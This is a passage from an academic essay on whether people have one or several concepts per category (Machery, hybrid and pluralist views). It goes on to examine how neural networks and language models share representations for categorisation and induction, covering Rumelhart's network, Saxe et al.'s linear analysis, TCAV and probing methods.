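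The coordination test is whether the two pieces of knowledge lead to conflicting judgements that the person considers equally authoritative. Weak tea consists almost entirely of H₂O, so it counts as water under a theory that identifies water with H₂O. But a prototype of water may include where it comes from, what people use it for and how it looks, and tea would not match that prototype well. If the woman concludes that tea isn't really water, whatever its chemistry, she has put one judgement above the other, and both pieces of knowledge can belong to one concept. If she thinks that tea is water and also that it isn't, and gives neither judgement priority, she has two concepts. Machery interprets a 1994 study by Barbara Malt as evidence that people do have two concepts of water, one based on H₂O and the other on typical properties.

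Machery contrasts this with the concept of a grandmother. People may believe both that grandmothers have grey hair and that a grandmother is the mother of a parent. These beliefs conflict over a woman who became a grandmother young, but people go by the belief about parents. They treat grey hair only as a rule of thumb, so there is no need to suppose that they have two concepts.

Machery and Seppälä (2011), in *Against hybrid theories of concepts*, looked for conflicts of this kind by asking people about pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Another pair was about whether whales are fish. Depending on the pair, between 20% and 80% of participants accepted both sentences. Machery explains this by proposing that people retrieve a theory of tomatoes when they read the first sentence and a prototype when they read the second.

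The result is suggestive, but I don't think it meets the test. The phrase "in a sense" invites people to look for some reading on which the sentence is true. More importantly, people can accept both sentences without considering both judgements equally authoritative. A gardener might accept that tomatoes are in a sense not a fruit, because nobody puts them in a fruit salad, and still think the botanical classification is the authoritative one. For some pairs, as few as 20% of people accepted both sentences. Machery and Seppälä describe their support for the heterogeneity hypothesis as tentative.

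The sentences are also all about categorisation. If people have two concepts of whales, their inferences should show it too. Someone who thinks of whales as fish in one sense might extend an unfamiliar property from sharks to whales after reading one sentence, and from cows to whales after reading the other. Testing this would give more evidence about whether people use the same concepts to categorise and to infer.

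### One concept with several parts

Hybrid theorists accept that people have a prototype, exemplars and a theory of dogs, but treat them as parts of one concept. They can even accept that different processes use different parts. They disagree with Machery about whether the parts are connected and coordinated well enough to count as one concept.

Vicente and Martínez Manrique, who defend a hybrid theory, think the coordination test is too strict. Suppose a friend points to your old, coffee-stained copy of *Madame Bovary* and says the book is nice. This is true of the text but false of the physical object. The word "book" therefore allows the same "in a sense yes, in a sense no" answers as "fruit". But the usual explanation is that people have one concept of books with two aspects, the text and the physical object. If so, people could accept both sentences about tomatoes and still have only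 one concept of tomatoes.

Scarantino makes a similar objection in *Evidence of Coordination as a Cure for Concept Eliminativism*. He thinks that the parts of a concept are coordinated if they work together in at least some higher cognitive processes, and that avoiding all conflict is only one way to do this. For example, people may form prototypes and theories partly by abstracting from exemplars, and their theories seem to influence which properties they include in a prototype. They may also use prototypes when they can see a thing in detail and theories when they can't, which would be a sensible division of labour even though the two never operate at the same time.

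Scarantino's best example draws on the psychologist Frank Keil, who found that when theories and appearances conflict, as with the skunk that came to look like a cat, people generally follow their theories for biological categories but not for artefacts. If judgements based on theories regularly overrule those based on appearances, the knowledge behind them passes Machery's own coordination test. So even on his test, the number of concepts may depend on the category, with one concept of skunks and perhaps two of tables. A few cases like tomatoes are not enough to show that people have several concepts of most categories.

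According to Vicente and Martínez Manrique, Machery later admitted that coordination may fail as a criterion. He challenged hybrid theorists to say instead what makes something part of a concept. The demand is reasonable because a theory that counted any two pieces of knowledge about dogs as parts of one concept could never be wrong. In *The heterogeneity of knowledge representation and the elimination of concept*, his reply to commentators, Machery (2010) still maintained that people represent many categories by distinct concepts of very different kinds.

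Weiskopf, in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, agrees with Machery on that point but wants to keep the word "concept". His position is known as pluralism. He counts prototypes, exemplars and causal models as kinds of concept, along with ideals, norms and some perceptual and linguistic representations. He objects to hybrids on two grounds. A concept containing everything a person knows about dogs would be too big for working memory, where people assemble their thoughts. And if people only ever use some of it at a time, the parts they use explain their behaviour, and there is little reason to add the whole.

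Vicente and Martínez Manrique have a good answer to the objection about working memory, which is that nobody needs to hold a whole concept in mind to use it. Even a pluralist who thinks that people store a prototype of dogs should expect them to recall only the relevant properties, so the same objection would count against prototypes. The other objection is harder to answer. To justify treating the parts as one concept, a hybrid theorist has to show that parts which don't directly produce a person's judgement still affect it.

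In *Concepts are Containers*, O'Shaughnessy and Sprevak (2024) count concepts another way. They think a concept is a container for stored knowledge about a single category, much as a DVD is a container for a film. People use "DVD" to mean the film when they say a DVD was boring, and to mean the title when they pick a DVD from a list. Similarly, psychologists use "concept" for the contents of the container and philosophers use it for the label. On this account, someone's prototype, exemplars and theory of dogs are three things in one concept.

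Machery thinks philosophers and psychologists are talking about different things. The container view would let them talk about the same thing, but it doesn't settle whether a container's contents work together. A prototype and a theory in the same container could influence each other constantly or never. We would still need to find out whether the knowledge used to recognise dogs also informs inferences about them.

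### Whether psychology should drop the word

Machery doesn't deny that people have bodies of knowledge that fit his definition of a concept, and *Review of Machery, 'Doing Without Concepts'* quotes a passage from the book where he says so. He argues that these bodies of knowledge don't form a natural kind, which he defines as a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of some causal mechanism. Water, for example, is a natural kind because its molecular structure makes samples of it behave alike. If prototypes, exemplars and theories have little in common, psychologists can't infer much about something from knowing that it is a concept.

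Machery holds that when a scientific term fails to pick out a natural kind, there is a presumption against keeping it, but that scientists should weigh the advantages and disadvantages before dropping it. He worries that the word "concept" leads psychologists to look for properties that all concepts share, or to argue over whether concepts are really prototypes or theories. If they spoke only of prototypes, exemplars and theories, they would have to ask how the different processes fit together. Dropping the word might make some sentences longer, but he considers that a minor drawback.

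Scarantino disputes the inference that if concepts have very different parts, they do not form a natural kind. An elephant's parts are very different from one another, but biologists can make many generalisations about elephants because those parts form an integrated whole. The same could be true of concepts if prototypes, exemplars and theories are parts of something larger. This reply works only if the hybrid theory is right, or close to right.

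Weiskopf replies to Machery that concepts are a functional kind, united by the job they do. They let a creature think about things it isn't perceiving, bring together information from different areas and combine ideas in new ways. He adds that the visual system may have its own prototypes, which differ from the ones people reason with and can combine freely with other concepts, and that psychologists need a word to mark the difference. I find this convincing, because Machery also distinguishes knowledge that many processes use from knowledge that only one uses. He therefore needs a name for the first kind, even if he doesn't call it a concept.

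Löhr (2023), in *Are concepts a natural kind?*, thinks the argument goes wrong at an earlier step. He denies that only knowledge retrieved by default should count as part of a concept, and he would not sort concepts by the type of information they contain. He argues that the way pieces of information are connected in memory matters more, because it determines how and when people retrieve them. He sees no relevant difference between prototypes, exemplars and theories in this respect. He does agree with Machery that it is pointless to argue over whether concepts are really prototypes, exemplars or theories.

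*Two uneliminated uses for concepts* (2010) also makes a more modest case for keeping the word "concept". It suggests that the word would be useful as a guide for inquiry even if psychologists found no important generalisations about concepts. This seems enough to answer the argument for elimination, because that argument depends on whether keeping the word does more harm than good. But it doesn't count against the heterogeneity hypothesis, since people could have several concepts of dogs whatever psychologists call them.

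### Evidence that could decide between several concepts and one

*Hybrid and pluralist accounts of concepts* (2023) points out that hybrid theories and pluralism both allow people to use a prototype or a theory on its own, and both hold that some link marks the two as representations of the same category. If the accounts agreed on everything else, whether to count one concept or several would be a matter of definition. They disagree about facts only if they make different predictions about how bodies of knowledge, such as prototypes and theories, affect each other.

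Vicente and Martínez Manrique propose a criterion they call functional stable coactivation. Two pieces of knowledge belong to one concept if the same stimulus activates both around the same time, if both contribute to the task even when only one directly produces the answer, and if this pattern stays much the same across tasks about the category. They don't regard these as strict conditions, and they expect concepts to have vague boundaries.

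Vicente and Martínez Manrique illustrate the criterion with ambiguous words. "Bank" can activate both the financial meaning and the riverside one, but the two compete, so they are separate concepts. "Book" seems to activate the text and the physical object together. A writer who says she has her next book in mind is talking about the text, but she can add that it will be heavy. They also cite findings that words with more senses and concepts with more properties are easier to process, and take this as a sign that knowledge can aid processing without being selected.

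An experimenter might ask a question about tomatoes that people could answer from the prototype alone, such as whether tomatoes are red. If a theory of tomatoes is part of the same concept, it should also become active and contribute to the answer, but if it is a separate concept, it could stay inactive or become active without contributing. The experimenter would also need to ask several different questions, because activation in one task could be due to the context.

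The criterion causes some trouble for hybrid theorists, though, because it implies that representations which compete can't be parts of one concept. A prototype and a theory of tomatoes may well compete when someone has to decide whether a tomato is a fruit. Slow answers to that question would then be evidence for two concepts, as Machery's search for conflict assumes. Hybrid theorists can reply that the criterion is about how the representations typically interact, so it would be important to test people on questions where the prototype and the theory agree as well.

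But a faster answer when they agree would not be enough either, because two separate processes can produce one. If both start at once and the person gives whichever answer comes first, she will on average be faster than with either process alone. In a made-up example, suppose the prototype process alone produces an answer within half a second on 30% of trials, and the theory process alone does so on 20%. If neither affects the other's speed, together they can do so on at most 50% of trials. If people answered that quickly on 60%, either at least one process would have to be speeding up the other, or the answer would have to come from a process that uses both bodies of knowledge. Such an experiment would need conditions that isolate each process, and psychologists don't yet know how to create them reliably.

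Another approach would be to change one body of knowledge and see what else changes. People could learn about an unfamiliar striped animal and later find out that its stripes come from its diet, which would alter their theory of the animal. On Machery's hypothesis, this should affect both categorisations and inductions that use the theory, but need not affect those that use a prototype or remembered examples. If the animal's theory and prototype are parts of an integrated concept, people should also give stripes less weight when they judge by overall resemblance. If the new fact changed how people categorise the animal but never what they infer about it, this would count against Machery, who thinks that each concept can serve both uses. A hybrid theorist could still say that each use has its own part of the concept.

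## A small network that learns categories and property inferences in one layer

In 1990, David Rumelhart introduced a small neural network that produces both the category names and the properties of living things from a single internal layer. It is therefore a good example of what to expect if categorisation and induction share a representation. Researchers can remove what such a network has learned about canaries being animals and see which of its other outputs change, which psychologists can't do with a person's knowledge. If the network is simple enough, researchers can calculate the result.

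### The Rumelhart network

Rumelhart wanted to show that a network could hold the information in a hierarchy like Collins and Quillian's, with canaries under birds and birds under animals, without storing the hierarchy itself. Rogers and McClelland (2003) adapted his network in *Semantic Cognition* to explain how children acquire this kind of knowledge, how adults use it and how people with dementia lose it.

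The input has one unit for each of eight living things, including a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and one unit for each of four relations, "ISA", "is", "can" and "has". A query switches on one item unit and one relation unit. For "canary" and "can", the network should switch on the output units "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing" and leave the others off. The "ISA" relation covers names and categories, so "canary" and "ISA" should switch on "bird" and "animal", among others.

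Two layers lie between the input and the output. Each item produces a pattern of activation in the first, which Rogers and McClelland call the Representation layer. This pattern combines with the relation in the second, the Hidden layer, which drives the output. The connections start with small random weights, and after each example a learning procedure called backpropagation changes them slightly to reduce the error. At first the network has no information that a canary is more like a robin than like an oak, because each item has its own input unit. But many of the correct outputs are the same for a canary and a robin, so training gradually gives them similar patterns in the Representation layer.

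Rumelhart tested the network on a sparrow, which was not in its training data. He kept the weights fixed and adjusted the activations in the Representation layer until the network produced "bird" under the ISA relation. He then used that pattern to query the other relations. The network strongly activated properties shared by the two birds in its training data, such as wings, feathers and flying, and partly activated properties that only one of them had, such as singing.

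This is property inheritance, since the only information about the sparrow was that it is a bird. But Rogers and McClelland point out that the network makes the inference without categorising the sparrow as a separate step. The label has no special role either. If the starting information had been that the sparrow has wings and flies, the same procedure would have found a similar pattern.

The sharing is less complete in the Hidden layer, where the pattern for an item depends on the relation. In a larger version of the network, all the plants had very similar Hidden patterns under "can", because the only thing a plant could do in the training data was grow. Under "is", which covered appearance, the plants were spread out, and the canary was as close to the flowers as to the other birds because the canary and the flowers were all pretty. When Rogers and McClelland taught the network that a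 maple "can" do something new, the property spread to all the plants, but a new "is" property spread less. People also extend different properties in different ways, as when they infer a hawk's anatomy from chickens and its feeding habits from tigers. The network shows how one store of knowledge could produce these differences.

Rogers and McClelland also simulated the experiment in which children had to decide whether a blackbird was like a flamingo, which shared its label, or like a bat, which it resembled. They taught the network about two new animals, Alpha and Beta, which differed in appearance, name, weight and blood temperature. A third animal, Tao, looked like Alpha but had Beta's name. For Tao, the network's output was 0.82 for Beta's cold blood and 0.14 for Alpha's warm blood. Its outputs for weight favoured the animal Tao looked like, with 0.61 for Alpha's one ton and 0.31 for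 Beta's ten tons. The children had also favoured the shared label for biological facts but not for weight.

The network treats blood and weight differently because, in its training data, things with the same name usually have the same parts, so the ISA and "has" relations produce similar patterns in the Hidden layer. It does this without anything resembling a theory of what animals are like inside. If things with the same name had usually shared colours instead, naming would have agreed with inferences about appearance. How closely categorisation and induction agree in such a network therefore depends partly on what it has learned and which property is being inferred.

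The result also depends on where a researcher intervenes. Cutting the connections from the ISA unit would stop the network from naming anything but leave its answers about properties intact, because that unit is off during all other queries. Changing the canary's pattern in the Representation layer would affect every answer about canaries. A researcher who tried only the first intervention might conclude that naming and inference have separate representations, when both use the Representation layer and separate only after it.

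### Categories as components

The Rumelhart network is too complicated to solve exactly. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) analysed a simpler network with no relation units, in which every unit adds up its weighted inputs. The activations in its one hidden layer are h = W¹x and its output is ŷ = W²h, where x identifies the item and W¹ and W² are tables of weights. Training adjusts both tables to bring ŷ closer to the item's actual properties.

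A version of their own example has four items and seven properties:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites such a table as a sum of components. Each component consists of a list of numbers for the items (v), a list of numbers for the properties (u) and a strength (s), which is called the singular value. Here there are four components. With the items in the order of the table, they are:

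- what all four share, with v = (½, ½, ½, ½) and strength √7, or about 2.65
- animal against plant, with v = (½, ½, −½, −½) and strength √3, or about 1.73
- canary against salmon, with v = (1/√2, −1/√2, 0, 0) and strength 1
- oak against rose, with v = (0, 0, 1/√2, −1/√2) and strength 1

The strengths come from counting shared properties. The canary shares three properties with itself, two with the salmon, and one each with the oak and the rose. Adding these counts with the signs of the first component gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, and with the signs of the second, 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For the third component, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1. The strengths are the square roots of these sums.

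Saxe and colleagues treat an item's number in a component as its degree of membership in a category, or its typicality, and the property list u as the category's prototype. The canary and the salmon are equally typical animals here, at ½ each. In the prototype for animal against plant, moving has a weight of 0.58, flying 0.29 and growing 0, since plants grow too. An item's typicality is the match between its properties and the prototype, and the prototype is an average of the items' properties, weighted by their typicality. The network learns both at once, without any information about which items are animals.

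This example has no output unit for "animal", so categorisation means only that the network's internal states separate animals from plants. An output unit for the word "animal" would behave like a unit for another property that the canary and the salmon share.

After training, an item's activation for each component is its number in v multiplied by the square root of the component's strength. The canary is then (0.813, 0.658, 0.707, 0), the salmon (0.813, 0.658, −0.707, 0) and the oak (0.813, −0.658, 0, 0.707). In a real network the components would be mixed across the hidden units, but this does not change the similarities. Similarity is calculated in the same way as a projection, and the canary's is about 1.59 to itself, 0.59 to the salmon and 0.23 to both the oak and the rose.

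Suppose the network now has to learn that canaries have a certain hormone. Saxe and colleagues add an output unit for the new property and change only the connections from the hidden layer to that unit, so that nothing the network already knows is disturbed. The smallest weights that give the canary an output of 1 are its own activations divided by their squared length. For any other item j, the output is then

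output for j = (h_j · h_canary) / |h_canary|²

For the salmon this is 0.59/1.59, or about 0.37, and for the oak it is 0.23/1.59, or about 0.14. The network therefore generalises the hormone more strongly to the other animal than to the plants. The formula has much the same form as Sloman's feature-based model of induction, but it compares learned patterns rather than lists of properties. It also divides by the squared length of the premise item's pattern instead of the conclusion item's.

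The same components also determine the order in which the network acquires its categories and inferences. The time it takes to learn a component is roughly inversely proportional to the component's strength, so the broadest distinctions come first. If each component were complete before the next began, a new property of the canary would spread as follows at each stage of training:

| Components learned | Output for salmon | Output for oak |
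|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Also animal against plant | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| All four | 0.37 | 0.14 |

When the network begins to distinguish animals from plants, it also stops extending the canary's new properties fully to oaks. Children's inferences narrow in a similar way as they get older. The analysis also predicts some false beliefs during learning. When the network has learned only the first two components, its output for whether a salmon can fly is 0.5, because it has learned that salmon are like canaries but not yet how they differ. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who believe that worms have bones.

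### Removing the animal/plant component

Each component supports both a classification and a set of inferences, so removing it should affect both. Saxe and colleagues did not remove a component from their network, but the effect is easy to work out from their equations. Setting the second activation of every item to zero changes the outputs for moving and having roots to 0.5 for all four items, so the network no longer separates animals from plants.

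The inferences change too. The canary's similarity to the salmon falls from 0.59 to 0.16, while its similarity to the oak rises from 0.23 to 0.66. A new property of the canary would therefore spread more to the oak than to the salmon. This reversal happens because the component for canary against salmon is still there and gives those two opposite signs, whereas no remaining component does so for the canary and the oak.

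If the component that separates canary from salmon were removed instead, the network could no longer tell the two animals apart, and a new property of one would extend to the other at full strength. It would still distinguish animals from plants, and its inferences from canaries to plants would remain weak. So the damage to induction matches the damage to categorisation, whichever component is removed. If the network used separate representations for classifying and inferring, it could lose the ability to classify while its outputs for the hormone stayed at 0.37 and 0.14.

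Changing the canary's category would be a more convincing test than deleting the distinction. Reversing the sign of the canary's second activation changes its output for moving from 1 to 0 and its output for having roots from 0 to 1. A new property of the oak would then extend to the canary with an output of 0.69, up from 0.14, and a new property of the salmon would no longer extend to it at all. The network would treat the canary as a plant in both respects, which deleting the distinction could not achieve.

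These calculations only illustrate what sharing implies. Saxe and colleagues list dementia in damaged networks among the phenomena that need nonlinear processing, so the figures are not predictions about patients. The analysis also assumes that learning is slow, that the inputs for different items are unrelated, and that learning a new property changes only the connections to its own output unit.

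The most important assumption is that the initial weights are small. Saxe and colleagues show that networks with large initial weights can learn the same outputs but end up with different similarities in the hidden layer. New properties spread according to those similarities, so two such networks could agree on every property in the training data and still make different inferences about a new one. In the extreme case, a network without a hidden layer could learn the whole table above but would not extend a new property of the canary to any other item, because the four items share no input units.

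The sharing in these networks also results from their design. All information about an item has to pass through one hidden layer, so every answer depends on the same pattern. The networks show that a single representation is enough for both categorisation and induction, but people and language models have many routes from input to answer and may not use the same one for both.

### An invented taxonomy in language models

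Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested whether the linear theory holds for language models trained on ordinary text. Earlier work on property inheritance in instruction-tuned models used real categories, which the models' training text had covered extensively, so Sobotka and colleagues invented both the things and their properties. They used two families of openly available transformers, Pythia and OLMo 2, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

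The invented world has eight entities with names such as "bisder" and "ruper". They form four pairs, the pairs form two groups of four entities, and the two groups make up the whole. Each of these seven groupings has two properties that all its members share, so every entity has six. The two members of a pair share all six, entities from different pairs in the same group share four, and entities from different groups share only two.

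The researchers expressed these facts in sentences such as "It is known that bisder gruffles deakly". None of the sentences referred to categories. The researchers started from partly trained models and continued training on the original text for 10,000 steps, with 32 passages in each step. For the first 5,000 steps, four of the 32 passages contained the invented facts, which made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens.

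To measure induction, they gave one entity an extra property, the probe property, and never attributed it to the other member of the pair, which they call the target. They also gave each of the six entities outside the pair a control property of its own. A model that has learned which entities belong together should think the target more likely to have the probe property than any of the controls. They summarise this as

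induction advantage = (1/|F|) Σ_f [ log p(P | f(E)) − (1/|C|) Σ_i log p(Cᵢ | f(E)) ]

where E is the target, P is the probe property, C is the set of six control properties, and F is a set of 12 sentence frames, ten of which did not occur in training. For example, if a model gave the probe property a probability of 0.02 and each control property a probability of 0.005 in every frame (invented numbers), the advantage would be log 4, or about 1.39.

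The measure is narrower than a human judgement about an argument. Each property consists of a verb and an adverb, and the researchers supplied the verb and compared the probabilities of the adverbs. A model can therefore have a positive advantage even when it gives the probe property a very low probability. Giving one continuation a higher probability than another need not amount to a judgement that the target has the property.

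Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B assigned the probe property the highest probability for the entity it belonged to. They assigned it a lower probability for the target, but one still clearly higher than for the control properties. This difference disappeared when Sobotka and colleagues left the shared properties out of the training data, so it must depend on what the entities had in common and not on chance features of their names.

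The models could also apply the grouping to properties that appeared only in a prompt. Sobotka and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on the shared properties alone, then gave them prompts that introduced the probe and control properties. The models extended the probe property within the pair. Each repetition in the prompt listed all of the new properties, so copying a recent adverb would not have favoured the right one. This version is closest to the experiments on people, who also apply familiar categories to an unfamiliar property. The models' grouping was not very firm, because a prompt that implied a different grouping eventually outweighed it.

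As the linear theory predicts, entities that shared more properties had more similar activations. Sobotka and colleagues then clustered the activations from one intermediate layer by pairing the entities and then pairing the pairs. The resulting tree matched the intended one perfectly for OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly for Pythia 160M, whereas activations before the invented facts did not produce the intended tree. This procedure always yields a tree of the right shape, so only the placement of the entities could be wrong. But eight entities can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, so a perfect match by luck is unlikely.

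The structure was also fairly fragile. When the invented facts stopped appearing, the models lost both the facts and the inductive pattern within a few hundred steps. Models with more ordinary training beforehand acquired the pattern more strongly, but larger models acquired it more weakly. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise each fact separately and so benefits less from grouping the entities. In support, they found that larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster and had a smaller induction advantage early in training.

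This explanation is plausible, but the experiment held the amount of invented text fixed, and larger models may need more of it. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training, so size was not the only difference. A weaker induction advantage is also not necessarily a failure. Over thousands of steps, the target appeared repeatedly with its six properties and never with the probe property. A model that learned from this that the target lacks the probe property would be predicting the text correctly. People in induction experiments usually learn a new fact once and have no such evidence against extending it.

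Sobotka and colleagues did not test their models on category membership. They say their method could include labels such as "is an animal", since a label is formally just another property that the members share. The linear network would treat a label the same way, but that is an untested assumption about language models. One reason to test it is that the children who learned which artificial creatures belonged together then ignored this when extending properties. A researcher could teach the model an invented category name for one member of a pair, then check whether it applies the name to the other member as readily as it extends the probe property.

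*Latent Taxonomies* also doesn't test whether changing the models' activations would change induction. Leaving out the shared properties altered everything the models learned from the invented sentences, including the tree and the inferences, so it can't show that one depends on the other. The paper is good evidence that language models learn to make inductions that follow a hierarchy nobody has described to them, and that a matching structure appears in their activations. It remains to be tested whether the models use that structure for induction, or would use it for categorisation.

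### Structure from copying

The gap matters because activations can come to match the structure of a task without being what the model uses to solve it. Suppose the words "apple", "bird", "milk" and 13 others are placed on a four-by-four grid, in an arrangement unrelated to their meanings. A random walk around the grid produces a long list in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. When Llama-3.1-8B reads such a list, it gradually learns to predict which words can come next. A two-dimensional plot of its average activations for each word then shows the 16 words arranged in the same grid.

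The model could do the task by copying, without learning or using a map of the grid. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, it must be next to "apple" on the grid, so predicting "bird" when "apple" appears again is always correct. Induction heads do this kind of copying with the help of other attention heads, called previous-token heads, which add information about each word to the activations of the word after it.

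Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads made the model much worse at the task but left the grid in its activations, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. Disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads disrupted the grid and stopped the model from improving as it read more of the list. Disabling 32 other heads chosen at random made little difference.

Previous-token heads could produce the grid as a by-product. The previous word is always a neighbour on the grid, so each word's activations come to include a little of its neighbours' activations. Averaging over many occurrences then makes neighbouring words similar. In a simulation with 16 random lists of numbers, a single round of mixing each list with its neighbours produced a recognisable grid. The simulation leaves out most of what happens in a transformer, and it doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only late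 in the list of words, even though the previous-token heads are active from the start.

The copying explanation can't apply directly to the tree that Sobotka and colleagues found, because their models learned it during training and kept it when the prompt contained no list of facts. But the tree could have an equally simple explanation. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that hierarchical structure in language models' activations comes from statistics about which words occur together. The two members of an invented pair occur with the same six properties, so learning to predict those properties correctly would tend to give the pair similar activations, whether or not the model extends new properties from one member to the other.

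In the linear network, such similarity also makes a new property spread. To test whether this is true of OLMo 2, a researcher could shift the target's activations towards those of an entity in another pair while the model reads the target's name. If the model uses the tree for induction, the probe property should become less likely for the target, and the other entity's control property should become more likely.

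## Concept directions found from labelled examples

In the linear network that Saxe and colleagues analysed, the direction that separates animals from plants follows from the table of properties. For a network trained on photographs or ordinary text there is no such table, so researchers have to find directions some other way. One way is to collect examples that people have labelled and look for a direction that separates them in the network's activations. (Sparse autoencoders find features without labels.)

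### A direction for stripes

The best-known early method of this kind is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They tried it on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers that are now out of date. These networks could label a photograph "zebra" but not "striped", and Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether stripes affected the "zebra" label.

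To find a direction for stripes, an analyst runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier divides the activation space with a flat boundary, with most of the striped photographs on one side. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

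She then takes photographs of zebras and works out whether a small step along v would raise the network's score for "zebra". Let f(x) be the activations that photograph x produces at the chosen layer, and let h be the function by which the later layers turn activations into a zebra score. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where the gradient, ∇h, lists how fast the zebra score rises with each activation. Suppose the layer has only two activations and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step towards stripes makes "zebra" more likely. If the gradient for another is (1, −1), the sensitivity is −0.2, and the same step makes "zebra" less likely.

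The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. If 80 out of 100 have one, the score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of each sensitivity, so a property gets a score of 1 even if every photograph's sensitivity to it is only slightly positive.

Any two sets of pictures will give a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times. They kept a result only if the scores differed significantly from 0.5. At one layer, a "dotted" direction had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the directions that passed, "striped" was always the most important for zebras.

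They also checked the scores against a known answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture, and varied how often the word was wrong. Each network could learn to use the picture or the word, and its accuracy on photographs without words showed which it used. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers their reliance on it depended on how often the words had been wrong. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. This is good evidence that the scores measure a concept's influence on the label, at least for concepts as easy to tell apart as a picture and a caption.

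### What the zebra score tests

TCAV defines stripes only by the analyst's examples. It starts with a test of categorisation, training a linear classifier to sort her striped pictures from random ones, and the direction is whatever best separates the two sets. If most of her striped pictures show animals, the direction may partly represent animals. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits CEOs wear. An analyst can reduce this problem by choosing the counterexamples more carefully. If she trains the classifier to separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones, the direction can't just represent patterned surfaces.

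Unlike a probe's accuracy, the sensitivity score depends on what the later layers do with the activations. But it measures the effect on one further classification. A high score means that evidence of stripes pushes the network towards the label "zebra", which is an inference from a property to a category. Induction would go from the category to a property that the photograph doesn't show, such as how the animal digests grass.

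GoogLeNet can't be tested on induction of this kind because it outputs only labels. Adapting the method would require a model that also predicts hidden properties. Researchers could then find a direction for zebras and measure how the model's prediction about digestion changes along it. Until someone does that, a TCAV score for stripes is evidence about how a network categorises zebras, but not about what else it would predict about an animal because it is a zebra.

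### Probes that learn the task themselves

A concept activation vector comes from a linear probe, which can succeed just by fitting its training pictures. When a layer has more activations than there are training pictures, a linear classifier can almost always separate the pictures, however the analyst labels them. With 30 striped pictures, 30 random ones and thousands of activations, it could separate any 30 of the 60 from the rest. The probe's accuracy is therefore informative only on pictures it was not trained on, which Kim and colleagues used when they compared accuracy across layers.

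A probe can label new examples correctly even when the activations don't encode the concept, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Suppose the activations for "dog" identify the word but not its part of speech. A probe can learn from its training data that "dog" is usually a noun and then give the right answer in new sentences. The grammatical information would be in the probe rather than the activations.

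To solve this, Hewitt and Liang gave the same probe a control task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe had to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

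| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags nearly as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. The first layer may have given higher accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

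*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a reasonable objection to control tasks, in which a probe is trained to predict a random tag for each word. Activations that identify a word already contain everything needed to look up its tag, which undermines the assumption that the activations lack the relevant information and only the probe can be responsible for success. A probe that had seemed selective on a different test scored 74.48% on the control task, and it is hard to say how much of that score was due to the probe itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how short a description of the labels can be when the activations are used to produce it. Control tasks still remain a standard baseline, and Barez and colleagues present them as one in their survey.

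The same check would work for a probe that detects dogs. A researcher could assign every breed and every household object to one of two arbitrary groups, for example with corgis and teapots in one and terriers and lamps in the other. If the probe learned these groups as easily as it learned to tell dogs from objects, its success with dogs would not show that the network treats corgis and terriers as similar. The researcher could also leave corgis out of the probe's training and then test it on them, since memorising the other breeds would not help it classify corgis.

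### Reading a direction and adding one

TCAV uses the same vector to read stripes from the activations and to change them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) showed that these two uses rest on separate versions of the hypothesis. The measurement version is that a linear probe can read a concept from the activations. The intervention version is that adding a vector to the activations changes a concept in the output without changing others. The paper also describes a subspace version, in which the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

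Park and colleagues use "concept" in yet another sense, to mean anything about the output that can vary while the rest stays fixed, such as whether the text is in English or French. They consider only concepts with two values.

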